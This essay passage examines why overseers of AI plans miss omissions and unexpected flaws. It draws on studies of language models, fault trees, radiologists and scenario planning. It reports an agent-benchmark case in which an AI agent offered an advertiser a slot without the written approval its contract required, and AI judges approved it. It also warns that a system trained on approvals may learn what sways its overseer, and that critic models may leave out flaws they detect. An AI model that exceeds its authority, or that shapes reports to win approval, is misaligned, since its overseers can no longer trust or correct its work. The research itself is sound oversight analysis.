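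They scored both tasks with a measure called $F_1$, which combines precision $P$, the share of the model's chosen words that are right, with coverage $R$, the share of the right words that it chose:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

If six words fit the rule and a model lists three of them plus one wrong word, then $P$ is 0.75, $R$ is 0.5 and $F_1$ is 0.6. A perfect score is 1.

The researchers gave 240 such problems to four sizes of the open model Qwen2.5. Judging scores rose from 0.60 for the smallest model to 0.77 for the largest, while listing scores rose from 0.26 to 0.48. Judging scores were at least 0.25 higher than listing scores at every size. On problems with whole numbers and rules such as "is even", the models judged almost perfectly (0.94 to 1.00) but scored only 0.66 to 0.79 at listing.

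Unlike the students, the models did not have to search their memories, because both tasks showed them all 15 words. They struggled to produce a complete set in one go, and two changes reduced this difficulty. The three smaller Qwen models scored at least 0.98 when they wrote the rule as a short program, which a computer then applied to the words. Letting models reason before answering cut the gap from 0.26 to 0.01 for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and from 0.08 to about 0.04 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

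Reasoning helped less when the models had to write tests for computer programs. Like the official, they had no simple rule to apply; they had to work out from a description what a correct program would do. With reasoning, the gap for Opus 4.8 fell from 0.27 to 0.10, while GPT-5.1 did not improve.

Davidson and colleagues studied a gap closer to the students'. They trained eight models on invented facts, such as the cures for made-up diseases. The models learned to recognize a correct answer before they could produce it, and when later trained on something else, they kept the ability to recognize it longer than the ability to produce it. The same gap appeared with real facts. Asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right one half the time, but it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. More reasoning did not close this gap. Reasoning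 lets a model apply a rule word by word, but it apparently does little to help it recall a half-learned fact.

### Wrong items are easier to spot than missing ones

An overseer often gets a list written by someone else, such as the risks an AI system has identified in its own plan. Chen and colleagues tested how well models review such lists. They gave each model a key of words that can express a certain meaning. Some keys were correct, some had two wrong words added, and some had two right words removed. Two mid-sized Qwen models caught 71% and 86% of the added words but restored only 10% and 15% of the missing ones.

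A reviewer can find an added word by checking each entry in turn, but to restore a missing word she has to generate it herself. The largest Qwen model restored 38% of the missing words, but it also proposed more than five unnecessary words for every correct key, compared with about one for the smaller models.

GPT-5.1's results looked much weaker once the researchers allowed for false alarms. They had it review lists drawn from the 15-word problems. It caught 94% of the wrong words, but it also proposed removing something from 64% of the correct lists, a difference of 30 percentage points. For missing words, the detection and false-alarm rates were 64% and 54%, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. The model could see all 15 words, so it could have found every omission by checking them one at a time.

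An earlier experiment, *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025), gave models a document and a copy with some lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The best of the 14 models averaged an $F_1$ of 0.71. Three of the models also looked for inserted lines, and they scored at least 0.86. Marking each gap with a placeholder raised scores for missing lines by 36% on average. Fu and colleagues suspect that the models' attention, which matches against text that is present, has nothing to match at a gap.

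The problem also affects medical records. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had AI judges score correct notes of doctor's appointments and versions of the same notes with one error. When the error was an added or altered fact, the judges gave the flawed note the lower score in 79% to 94% of cases, depending on their design. When a fact was missing, they did so in only 50% to 63% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. The judges did better if they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Like the students' master list, this replaced an open question with several smaller ones. Even so, the two best methods flagged only 25% and 37% of the notes with omissions, with false-alarm rates of 3% and 6%.

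People may not share this weakness to the same degree. Fox and colleagues cite a separate study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors. People do, however, overlook missing branches in fault trees, which are diagrams of the ways a system can fail. Physicians have read many notes and know what a complete one contains, but the official has probably never seen a complete list of the risks in a thirty-year water plan.

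### Nothing on the master lists was new to the students

The master lists contained items such as good pay, interesting colleagues and a convenient location. The researchers had collected these items through brainstorming, conversations with earlier students and, for the internship study, the participants' own answers. A student who had forgotten about location still knew what it was and could tell at once whether it mattered to her, so the results are about objectives people overlook rather than ones they cannot imagine.

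Recognizing an objective also requires some knowledge. Davidson and colleagues found that when a fact had barely appeared in a model's training data, the model could neither produce nor recognize it. Similarly, the official may not recognize "avoids compaction of the clay" on a master list as one of her objectives if she has never heard that pumping out too much groundwater can make the land sink. Like the description of the coal-burning world, the list would have to state the effect in familiar terms, such as "keeps houses and roads from sinking".

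The people who write master lists overlook things too. The first list for choosing a business school omitted the school's ranking, and the researchers added it only after several students had written it in. Pooling many people's lists, as Keeney did at Seagate, is a good way to catch such omissions, but it cannot supply an objective that none of the contributors could have thought of.

Recognizing a bad outcome also takes more than ticking an objective. The master lists stated each objective in a short phrase on its own line, so the students could easily notice it and only had to decide whether it mattered to them. A student can tick "compensates me well" without reading a contract, but the official has to work out from forty pages about canals and prices whether the villages will keep their wells. Bond and colleagues did not test whether the longer lists led anyone to a better choice.

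## Flaws people overlook until someone points them out

The official's plan may leave out a danger, or mention it only in half a sentence on page 31. She then fails at the first or second step of recognition, before her values or her understanding of consequences can make a difference.

### A car that will not start

Engineers use fault trees to work out how a system could fail. A fault tree is a diagram with the failure at the top and its possible causes branching out below. The method is most useful for technologies too new to have accident statistics, but without those statistics it is hard to tell whether a tree is complete.

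*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested whether people notice when branches are missing from a diagram of the possible causes of a familiar failure, a car that won't start. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the instructions and the main results. One group of 93 students saw a tree with six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Two smaller groups saw trees without three of the named branches. Everyone imagined 100 delays caused by a car that would not start, and estimated how many belonged to each branch. The instructions warned all three groups that the named branches probably did not cover everything.

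Someone who allows for branches missing from the tree should add those branches' share to "all other problems". Students who saw the full tree attributed 19.5% of the delays to the starting system, 14.4% to the ignition, 5.1% to mischief and 7.8% to other problems. Students who saw the tree without the first three of these branches should therefore have attributed 46.8% to other problems, but they attributed 14.0%.

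| Who saw the shortened tree | Missing branches | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" if they had allowed for the gap | "Other" as they estimated it | Share of the gap they allowed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

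Most of the missing share went to the branches that remained. The battery, for example, rose from 26.4% to 43.2% in the first group.

The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the gaps as the students. In the last column, the mechanics allowed for two and a half times as much of the same gap as the students did, but this difference is uncertain because only 16 mechanics saw the shortened tree and 13 saw the full one. The mechanics who saw the shortened tree still overlooked most of the gap, even though those who saw the full tree attributed a quarter of all failures to the ignition alone.

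The experiment compares people's estimates with other people's estimates rather than with garage records. It therefore shows only that estimates depend heavily on what the diagram includes, not which group was right about cars.

In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail in the first place. When Fischhoff and colleagues split one branch into two, people gave the two parts together more weight than they had given the whole. If the official reacts the same way, a plan will look safer to her when its list of risks is short, and a system trained on her approvals could drift toward short lists without anyone intending it.

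### Why "other" stays too small

The usual explanation is *availability*, the tendency to judge something likely if examples come to mind easily. A student who sees "ignition system" remembers damp mornings and worn spark plugs, but one who sees only "all other problems" has to think of those causes unprompted and comes up with few.

There are two other possible explanations. The categories may be ambiguous, so someone whose tree lacks a branch for the starting system may file a corroded cable under "battery" and count it there instead. People may also find the tree credible, assume that whoever drew it included everything important, and reasonably conclude that the rest is minor.

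In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested all three explanations: availability, ambiguity and credibility. They varied how credible the story behind the tree was and, in separate tasks, had people generate causes and sort causes into categories. Availability caused much of the underestimation, and ambiguity added to it where the categories overlapped. Credibility caused none of it, although people had clear ideas of what a credible tree looks like.

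*Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005) proposes that people start by giving every listed event an equal share and then adjust too little. Each share is 14% with seven branches and 25% with four, so the estimates depend on how the list divides up the possibilities. In five studies, people who knew the subject better were less biased toward equal shares, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed the bias. The paper argues that availability and ambiguity cannot fully explain this. FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in a replication atlas, lists a 2025 repeat of a related study as mixed because most of the effects reappeared but were weaker.

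A tendency to give each branch an equal share is unlikely to explain the car experiment alone. It would pull "other" toward 25% on a tree with four branches, yet the first group of students put it at 14%. Some of the missing causes probably never came to mind for the students.

The dispute matters because the explanations call for different remedies. If credibility were to blame, telling the official that the list's author is unreliable might be enough. If availability is to blame, a general warning like the one the students had already received does little, and someone has to name the missing branch or make her search for it. Bond and colleagues prompted such a search by telling students that people usually miss more than half of their objectives. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject adjusted better for missing branches, but still not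 enough.

### The gorilla in the lung scan

People can overlook a flaw in a future even when its description is complete. In a well-known experiment, people watch a video and count how often the players in white shirts pass a ball. About half of them fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit who walks through the scene. Psychologists call this *inattentional blindness*, the failure to notice something fully visible but unexpected while concentrating on a task.

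Unlike counting passes, the task in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013) was work the participants had done for years. Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search the chest scans of five patients for lung nodules, small growths that can be an early sign of cancer. Each scan was a stack of 100 to 500 images with about ten nodules, according to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*. The researchers inserted a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule into the last stack. National Geographic reported that it faded in over three images and out over two more.

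Twenty of the 24 radiologists did not report the gorilla. They spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the images that contained it, so they had not rushed. They scrolled past it more than four times on average, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The (Really Scary) Invisible Gorilla*. An eye tracker showed that 12 of the 20 had looked straight at it.

The eye-tracking result complicates oversight because an organization can easily log that an official had page 31 open for two minutes, but it can't tell from the log whether she noticed the sentence about the marsh.

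The researchers also tested 25 people without medical training, and all of them missed the gorilla. The Association for Psychological Science took this as a sign that experts are somewhat less prone to such blindness. Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024) are more cautious in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, because so few people in either group saw the gorilla that the comparison is weak evidence about expertise. A later, much larger survey hid a gorilla's head in a chest X-ray. Only 34 of 699 anesthesiologists and residents reported it, and experience made little difference.

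### Findings that mattered to the patient

One fair objection is that looking for gorillas is not part of a radiologist's job. The gorilla was also dark, whereas the nodules were bright, and people tend to notice unexpected objects that resemble what they are looking for. The radiologists may have missed the gorilla simply because they were good at ignoring dark shapes.

A study that Hults and colleagues review partly answers this objection. Fifty radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules, and the last scan also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Thirty-three failed to report the mass, and 15 missed the lymph nodes. The mass lay outside the chest wall, where nobody looks for lung nodules.

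Another study shows how much it helps to know what to look for. It used brain scans of 60 patients who all had a certain kind of lesion. Radiologists who read the scans in the ordinary way found the lesions in 65% of the patients. Two radiologists told to look for that kind of lesion found at least one in about 93% of the patients, on average. Because every patient had lesions, the study could not measure false alarms.

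Hults and colleagues doubt that many of the medical studies isolate inattentional blindness, because a radiologist who knows that other problems may turn up is dividing her attention. That is a different failing and may have different remedies. People who score well on tests of attention and memory also do better when they divide their attention, so a hospital could select for high scores. But an analysis of 38 articles found that those scores hardly predict who will notice something truly unexpected, so a water authority could not solve this problem by hiring more attentive officials. Hults and colleagues suggest a second review by people with different goals or expectations. For the water plan, that might mean a fisheries biologist or someone who farms below the marsh.

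### What a pointer changes

When the researchers showed the image again after the experiment, all the radiologists saw the gorilla. The image and their knowledge of anatomy were the same, but now they knew that something was there and where to look. Likewise, if someone points out the marsh, the official only has to confirm one claim instead of certifying a whole plan.

How much this helps overall depends on how often someone gives her the right pointer. Let $c$ be the chance that a critic names a plan's fatal flaw, $p$ the chance that the official then confirms it, and $u$ the chance that she finds it without being told. Then

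$$\text{catch rate} = c\,p + (1 - c)\,u$$

Suppose she finds 35% of such flaws by herself and confirms 90% of those a critic names. If the critic names 60% of them, she confirms 54% of the total and finds another 14% by herself among the rest. She then catches 68%, nearly twice as many as she would alone.

This assumes that she reads the rest of the plan as carefully as before. She may not, because a critic who mentions only the marsh seems to imply that the rest is fine. If $u$ drops from 35% to 10%, her catch rate falls from 68% to 58%, which is still clearly better than having no critic. But if the critic names only one fatal flaw in five, the same drop lowers her catch rate to 26%, and she would do better without the critic.

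There is some evidence from surgery that a helpful display can make people overlook problems. In one experiment from Hults and colleagues' review, 32 surgeons and trainees steered a small camera through the head of a model cadaver. Those who had an overlay outlining the arteries and nerves steered more accurately. The researchers had planted a loose screw and a displaced optic nerve, and 12 of the 17 people with an ordinary display noticed at least one of them, compared with 1 of the 15 who had the overlay.

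In another experiment, participants only watched a video of an operation, and the overlay made no difference. Three of the 39 participants who also had to count the instruments' movements noticed a swab at the edge of the picture, compared with 16 of the 34 who just watched. The extra work may therefore do more harm than the overlay itself, and an official who has to answer a long list of minor criticisms has extra work too. Radiologists who find one abnormality also become less likely to find a second in the same image, so correctly pointing out a small flaw to the official could make her miss a large one.

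### AI critics and debaters

People who know a plan well enough to criticize it are scarce, so AI systems are an obvious substitute. For *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to criticize summaries of short texts. People who read these critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. The critiques helped even with summaries that other people had written to mislead. However, the models seemed able to detect some flaws that they left out of their critiques. Such a model can rate a plan as poor without identifying a flaw for the official to check.

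Critics also report flaws that don't exist. McAleese and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model to find errors in computer code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but its false reports could lead a reviewer into a mistake she would not have made alone. Reviewers who worked with the critic caught about as many bugs as it did by itself and reported fewer imaginary ones. The people helped mainly by rejecting false reports, a job that suits them if confirming a flaw is easier than finding one.

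The rarer bad plans are, the more false pointers the official must filter out for each real one. Of the 1,000 plans from before, 10 are bad. If a critic names the flaw in 8 of the bad plans but also raises a false one in a fifth of the good plans, the official has 206 pointers to check, and 198 of them are wrong. If she falls for one false pointer in ten, she rejects about 20 good plans. That is far fewer than the 99 she rejected when she had to judge whole plans, but it requires 206 investigations.

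Pointing out a possible flaw can mislead people even when the evidence is against it. Slovic and colleagues note that discussing an unlikely hazard can make it seem more probable, because people can now picture it. Biologists learned this in the 1970s, when they publicly raised the remote risk that newly engineered organisms might escape from their laboratories. At first the public praised them for acting responsibly. Then the scariest scenarios got the most publicity, and many people in the debate forgot that the dangers were hypothetical.

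A second critic can answer the first, as in a *debate*, where two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), people judged questions about stories they had not read, while the debaters could quote from the text. The judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without one. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025), the judges assessed claims on topics about which people already have strong opinions, such as COVID-19. They were more accurate after hearing two opposing AI advisers than after hearing one.

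These results are encouraging, though even with the debate Khan's judges got about one question in eight wrong. The answers were also in the stories, so a debater could win by quoting the right passage, but no passage settles whether a region is worse off without its marsh. An honest critic also might not always be able to name what is wrong with a future.

### A workday graded without a checklist

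AI systems increasingly act as judges too. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tested how well they judge with and without a list of what to look for. In the benchmark, an AI agent spends a simulated workday as an employee of a small organization, with other AI systems playing its colleagues. The 100 tasks come with 566 checks, each for one thing the agent must or must not do, and the agent passes a task only if it passes every check.

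In one task, the agent is the programming director of a television station. A network broadcast displaces a local show, and an advertiser loses its slot. The agent updated the listings and informed its colleagues without error. But in two of three attempts, OpenAI's Astra 6.2, the strongest model in the test, also offered the advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had agreed in writing. The advertiser's contract, which the agent had in its files, required that agreement.

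Barres and colleagues then gave five AI models the records of 446 workdays, without the checks, and asked only whether the agent had handled each workday well. They ran each model on each record three times. Four of the five models answered no for only 22% to 38% of the failed workdays.

The researchers went through the reasons the models gave for their approvals, and looked for every failed check that human reviewers had consistently rated as fair:

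| What the approving judge did with the lapse | Share of lapses |
|---|---|
| Never mentioned it | 47% |
| Described it and called it right | 39% |
| Named it as a problem but let it go | 14% |

In the first row, the judges seem to have missed the flaws, although they may have noticed them and left them out of a short explanation. Pointing out the flaws could help there. It would help less in the second row, where the judges had already seen the act and approved of it. The unapproved offer belongs mostly in the second row. The judges answered yes in all 30 readings of the two failed days, and in 19 of them they described the offer and endorsed it. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 reasoned that "the slot is hers to schedule". To change that verdict, a critic would have to cite the contract as well as the email. A critic therefore often needs to show both where the flaw is and why it is a flaw.

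Some of these approvals may reflect a more lenient standard. The advertiser task has 12 checks, and in one of the failed attempts the agent failed only this check. A reasonable manager might say that such a day went well on the whole. This explanation best fits the last row, where the judge saw the problem and weighed it, but it doesn't fit judges who thought the offer was correct.

An AI judge given the checks was much more reliable than the five unaided models. The benchmark's own judge, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, ruled on one check at a time, and its rulings matched those of human reviewers in 97.8% of cases once the reviewers had discussed their disagreements. Before that discussion, two reviewers agreed on only 90.4% of rulings, so people can make mistakes even on a narrow question about a single act. The comparison with the unaided models is imperfect because both the judge and the question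 were different. But a model from another family agreed with 96.6% of the judge's rulings, which suggests that the checks matter more than the choice of judge.

Barres and colleagues conclude that judges without the checks share the agent's view of the work. An AI system used to critique another may therefore approve of the flaws it should point out. People set the benchmark's standard. Researchers chose 100 tasks from 510 candidates, two reviewers read nearly every task, and a separate team rated the individual checks for fairness. Of those 562 ratings, 501 were favorable, so people largely agreed with the rules once they saw them written down.

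That work was possible because people already know what can go wrong in an office. The official's advisers know less about the next thirty years, and even specialists overlook some of what can go wrong. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their cables ran too close together. An engineer could have thought of that, and a colleague could have pointed it out to her on the plans. According to Slovic and colleagues, the insecticide DDT came into wide use before scientists had considered the side effects that later made it look like a mixed blessing. A reviewer at the time could have gone through the whole list of checks and found none about those side effects.

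## Scenario planning: what changes when people are shown a future

Planners who worry about failures that haven't happened yet often use *scenario planning*. They write several detailed stories about how the future might go and have managers test their plans against each one. Government agencies in the United States and France began doing this in the 1950s. By 1981, 38% of Fortune 1000 companies reported using it, according to a survey cited in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014).

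The official could use scenario planning for her water plan. Reading about a dry, half-empty region might change her opinion of the plan, but the new opinion might not be more accurate, and she might not act on it. Advocates of the method often treat a change of mind as evidence that the new opinion is more accurate and that the person will act on it.

### Two uncertainties and four futures

In the usual method, planners first choose a decision and a time horizon and list the forces that could affect the outcome. They then set aside whatever is already settled. *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) gives the example of heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges: anyone who knows about it can tell that something extraordinary will happen at Rishikesh within two days, and further downstream a few days later. Planners then pick the two most important uncertain forces, give each two possible values, and write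 a story for each of the four combinations.

Pierre Wack tried scenario planning around 1970, when he worked for the French arm of the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell. He was uncertain how much natural gas France would have, which mattered because gas was the only fuel that could compete with oil. He was also uncertain whether France would keep the rules that favored national oil companies and severely limited Shell's market share.

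| | France keeps its rules | France opens its market |
|---|---|---|
| **Little gas** | Oil keeps its customers, but Shell's share stays small | Oil keeps its customers, and Shell can win more of them |
| **Plenty of gas** | Oil loses customers, and Shell's share stays small | Oil loses customers, but Shell can compete for the rest |

An investment that pays off in all four cells is *robust*, while one that pays off in a single cell is a bet on that future. Wack found the exercise disappointing because it combined uncertainties that everyone already knew about and led to simplistic strategies that contradicted one another. Like the conservationist's table, the grid also leaves out whatever its makers didn't think of, such as an oil embargo.

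### Shell before the oil shock

Wack later led scenario work for the whole Shell group. His team's first global set, from 1971, had four scenarios. One continued existing trends. In another, the oil-producing countries tripled their tax take; in a third, the world economy grew slowly; and in the fourth, coal and nuclear power displaced oil. Senior managers found the set reasonable but could do nothing with it. They were used to risk and regularly spent millions on wells that might be dry, but geological theory guided their drilling decisions, and the scenarios offered no comparable guidance.

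The team then looked at what each oil producer would want. Iran's reserves would probably start shrinking after about five years, so it would gain more from raising prices than from pumping faster. Saudi Arabia would soon earn more than it could usefully spend, so it had good reason to leave oil in the ground. According to Wack, no country had both ample reserves and enough uses for the income. Since demand was rising quickly, his team concluded that a shortage was coming.

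In September 1972 they presented six scenarios in two families. In the A family, oil prices rose sharply by the end of 1975, and the three scenarios differed in how the world responded. In the B family, there was enough oil to meet demand. Its main purpose was to show managers what they had to believe to carry on as before. One version, the "three miracles" scenario, required huge discoveries in every oil region at once, producers willing to drain their reserves for other countries' benefit, and no wars or accidents, because there would be no spare capacity to replace lost production.

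Top managers took notice, mainly because the B family of scenarios "destroyed the ground many of them had chosen ...". The next level of management had unusually long meetings and seemed appreciative. Yet over the following months, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centers were actively preparing for a future from the A family.

The four steps of recognition don't explain this well. The managers had an accurate description, the planners had traced the consequences for them, and they already knew that a disrupted oil supply is bad. More likely, they didn't believe it would happen, or didn't see what it meant for their own refinery or tanker fleet. Someone who recognizes that a described future is bad still has to judge whether it will happen. The official has to make both judgments, because the future her plan describes may be bad and the description may also be inaccurate.

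For 1973, Wack made the shock the baseline and dropped the B family. To reach managers who were still optimistic, he added two "phantom" scenarios in which the shock came five or fifteen years late, so that they could work out how much they would regret preparing too early. He also told exploration managers that they were about to lose most of their concessions, and refiners and marketers that they were about to be in a low-growth industry. By his account, he persuaded most managers, and the embargo that October convinced the rest.

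Shell (2013) gave a simpler account in an anniversary book, writing that its decision makers were "mentally prepared for the worst because they had already imagined it". Schoemaker and Phadnis (2025), in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, write that Shell ignored its first scenarios because a small group in London had developed them without involving enough top leaders. That roughly fits what Wack says about 1972, so the question is how much changed in 1973. Wack is the main witness, and he was writing about his own work twelve years later. The clearest change he names is that Shell gave its national companies more freedom to make decisions, which helped them adjust faster. He does not compare Shell with an oil company that had no scenarios.

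Scenarios also did not always keep Shell out of trouble. The magazine strategy+business points to extremely costly failed investments in the 1970s and 1980s that scenarios might have helped Shell avoid. Schoemaker and Phadnis note that Shell failed to anticipate the fall of the Berlin Wall. If Shell's scenarios were never really about prediction, as Harvard Business Review (2013) says, these failures may not count against the method, but the oil shock should not count as a success for it either.

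Wack writes that when an accurate set of scenarios failed to influence managers, he redesigned it around their concerns until it did. His team was right about oil, but the same techniques would have helped a team that was wrong. Overseers of AI face a similar risk, because training a system on an official's approvals would push it to learn what influences her, whether or not its description of the region was accurate.

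### Experts before and after reading a scenario

Phadnis and colleagues tested the method in three workshops at US transportation agencies. Executives, planners and other invited experts assessed investments such as highways, rail lines and ports for the next thirty years. Each agency intended to use the assessments in its own planning.

A few days before the workshop, the experts said whether the agency should make each investment and how sure they were. The researchers then assigned each expert at random to one of three or four scenarios, balancing the groups by type of employer. The experts read their scenario, watched a video about it, and discussed it in a group. They divided 100 points among the investments that would be useful in that future, vetoed one to three that would be wasteful, and answered the original questions again. After lunch they saw all the scenarios, compared the groups'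 results, and answered a third time.

At an ocean port, experts changed their recommendation or their confidence in 71% of 404 judgments after a single scenario. Of the changed judgments, 63% became more favorable to an investment when the group had found it useful in its scenario, compared with 31% when the group had found it wasteful.

This result is less reassuring than it looks. Each expert read about one randomly assigned future but was judging the investments for the next thirty years in general. Reading a high-growth scenario gave the experts no evidence that high growth was coming, yet their advice shifted to suit it. Some of the shift may be reasonable, because working through one future can help an expert discover an overlooked use for a rail line. Some agreement was also to be expected, because the experts' own votes helped determine which investments counted as useful.

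The experts were no more or less confident overall after seeing all the scenarios. At the port, their average confidence was 81% before and after, although 69% of the individual judgments changed. At a state transportation department, 55% of the judgments changed, and the number of "no" recommendations rose from 69 to 94 out of 343. There was no control group, so some of these changes may have occurred only because people give slightly different answers when asked twice.

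Experts who started out certain changed their judgments less. In both workshops, only about 36% of their judgments changed after they read one scenario. They may have resisted what they read, but the scale also limited how far they could move, since an expert already at the top could not become more favorable. If certainty does make a judgment harder to change, an official who is sure that the region will never run dry may get little from reading about a drought.

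### How detail makes a story feel likely

Suppose the official wants to know how likely it is that most of the region's farmers will leave within thirty years. She puts the chance of a long drought at 30%. If there is one, she thinks the farmers have a 50% chance of leaving, and otherwise 10%. Then

$$P(\text{farmers leave}) = 0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.22$$

$$P(\text{drought and farmers leave}) = 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.15$$

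The story with the drought must be less probable, because it covers only some of the ways the farmers could leave. But it can easily feel more probable. Without the drought, she may picture ordinary years, see no reason for anyone to leave, and estimate a chance near 10%. With the drought, their departure makes sense, and she may give the 50% chance that they leave if a drought comes, forgetting that it may never come.

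Psychologists call this the *conjunction effect*. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would then break off. The second group gave higher estimates.

Shell's planners used the same arithmetic to make a reassuring scenario less convincing. Their exploration staff gave each oil region a 30% chance of yielding the reserves that the "three miracles" scenario required. With only three regions, the chance of success in all three would be $0.3^3$, or 2.7%, if the outcomes were independent. Managers had been assuming that enough oil would be found without noticing how many separate successes this required.

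The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that the effect can also mislead specialists who consider many futures. According to *Mind Wide Open*, an essay on his work, he had political experts imagine scenarios for the breakup of Canada and for Japan's economy. Beforehand, the probabilities they gave to the possible outcomes added up to about 100%. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158%. The experts gave an outcome a higher probability once they had a plausible story for it, but did not lower the others to compensate. Similarly, people give a possible cause of failure more probability when a fault tree lists it separately.

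They also raised their estimates for events that didn't happen. This is weaker evidence of a mistake, because Quebec came within about one percentage point of voting for independence in 1995, so it wasn't foolish to take the risk seriously. But 158% would have been wrong whatever happened in Canada. The specialists Tetlock calls "foxes" made this error most. Foxes are open to many ideas and usually forecast better than "hedgehogs", who rely on one big theory, but here the hedgehogs avoided the error by dismissing the odd scenarios.

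An expert who adds up her estimates can see that something is wrong, but the official reads only one thirty-year description and has no total to check. An alarming description may lead her to reject a good plan because of a vivid but improbable disaster. If the description is attractive, every added detail about schools and orchards can make success feel more certain, even though each is another thing that has to go right.

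### Confidence and accuracy

Experiments have produced mixed results on whether scenarios reduce overconfidence, though consultants often recommend them for that purpose. In 1993, Schoemaker had MBA students forecast quantities such as profit margins and market shares, and they gave wider ranges after working with scenarios. He suggested that one bias was counteracting another, because a detailed story makes an unusual future feel likely and leaves people less sure of the one they expected. Phadnis and colleagues point out that he had no control group.

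In *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting* (Kuhn and Sniezek, 1996), 186 participants read one scenario, two scenarios or none, then made forecasts for the next fifty years on subjects such as world population and Chicago's murder rate. Reading any scenario made people more confident in their forecasts, and reading two conflicting scenarios did not make them less confident than reading one.

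These results may conflict less than they seem to. Kuhn and Sniezek distinguish people's stated confidence from the width of the range they give for an answer, and the number and type of scenarios did affect that width. A reader can feel better informed and still allow for more possibilities. But neither her confidence nor the width of her range measures how close her best guess is to the truth.

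In *When providing best-case and worst-case scenarios can be detrimental to judgmental demand*, Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) gave 68 business students graphs of past weekly sales for six phones and tablets and asked them to forecast the next week's sales. Some students also got an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for each product. Forecasts by students without scenarios were off by 17 units on average, compared with 24 units for those given mild scenarios and 23 for those given strong ones. A standard forecasting program that used only the past sales data was off by 11. The scenarios also did not correct overconfidence, since nearly all the students underestimated how much sales varied.

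The researchers suspect that students believed whichever scenario matched the latest week's sales. If sales had just risen, the optimistic scenario would have seemed to explain why, leading students to give too much weight to noise. An official who reads a wet and a dry scenario after a rainy summer could make the same mistake. However, the test was harsh because the researchers had generated the sales figures at random around a fixed level, so the scenarios contained no useful information.

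Training people to think in scenarios has improved their forecasts of real events a little. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes a contest in which volunteers estimated the chances of events such as Italy's Silvio Berlusconi leaving office by the end of 2011. One group had about 45 minutes of training in imagining more futures. A second learned to start from how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates, and a third had no training.

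The researchers measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened, so lower is better. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. Among people who worked alone, first-week scores averaged 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training. Across the first year, scenario training reliably beat no training, and probability training beat both.

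Tetlock was one of the researchers. The scenario lesson included warnings against letting probabilities add up to more than 100% and against predicting too much change. These warnings may therefore have contributed as much to the improvement as the imagined futures did. For the official, the easiest version would be to ask, before she reads any story about this water project, how often similar projects have failed.

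Scenarios may still help with other errors. *Framing bias* is the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are presented as gains or as losses, for example when a plan for 600 farms is said to "save 200" rather than "lose 400". In an experiment with 252 graduate management students, Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, found that scenario planning reduced this bias. Decision quality was also higher with scenario planning than with traditional planning tools, but the students rated that quality themselves.

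### Imagining that the plan has already failed

In a *premortem*, a team leader announces that the plan has failed spectacularly, and everyone writes down reasons for the failure before sharing them. The psychologist Gary Klein promoted the method in 2007. In one of his examples, a team was developing software for planning air campaigns. One member had said nothing until the premortem, when he pointed out that the software would run poorly on the laptops used in the field. He already knew about the flaw, and the exercise gave him an occasion to mention it.

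In a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, people who imagined that an event had certainly happened produced about 30% more reasons for it than people who imagined that it might. The researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good. As Collins explains in *The premortem*, Klein therefore overstated the finding when he said it showed a 30% increase in people's ability to identify reasons correctly.

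In later experiments, premortems also made people less confident. Collins describes one by Veinott and colleagues (2010), in which 178 students evaluated a lockdown plan for H1N1 flu. A premortem lowered their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. After the students proposed solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) gave 53 students a much simpler plan, which was to change their email passwords within five days of a possible security breach. Imagining failure again lowered confidence compared with imagining success or doing an unrelated task.

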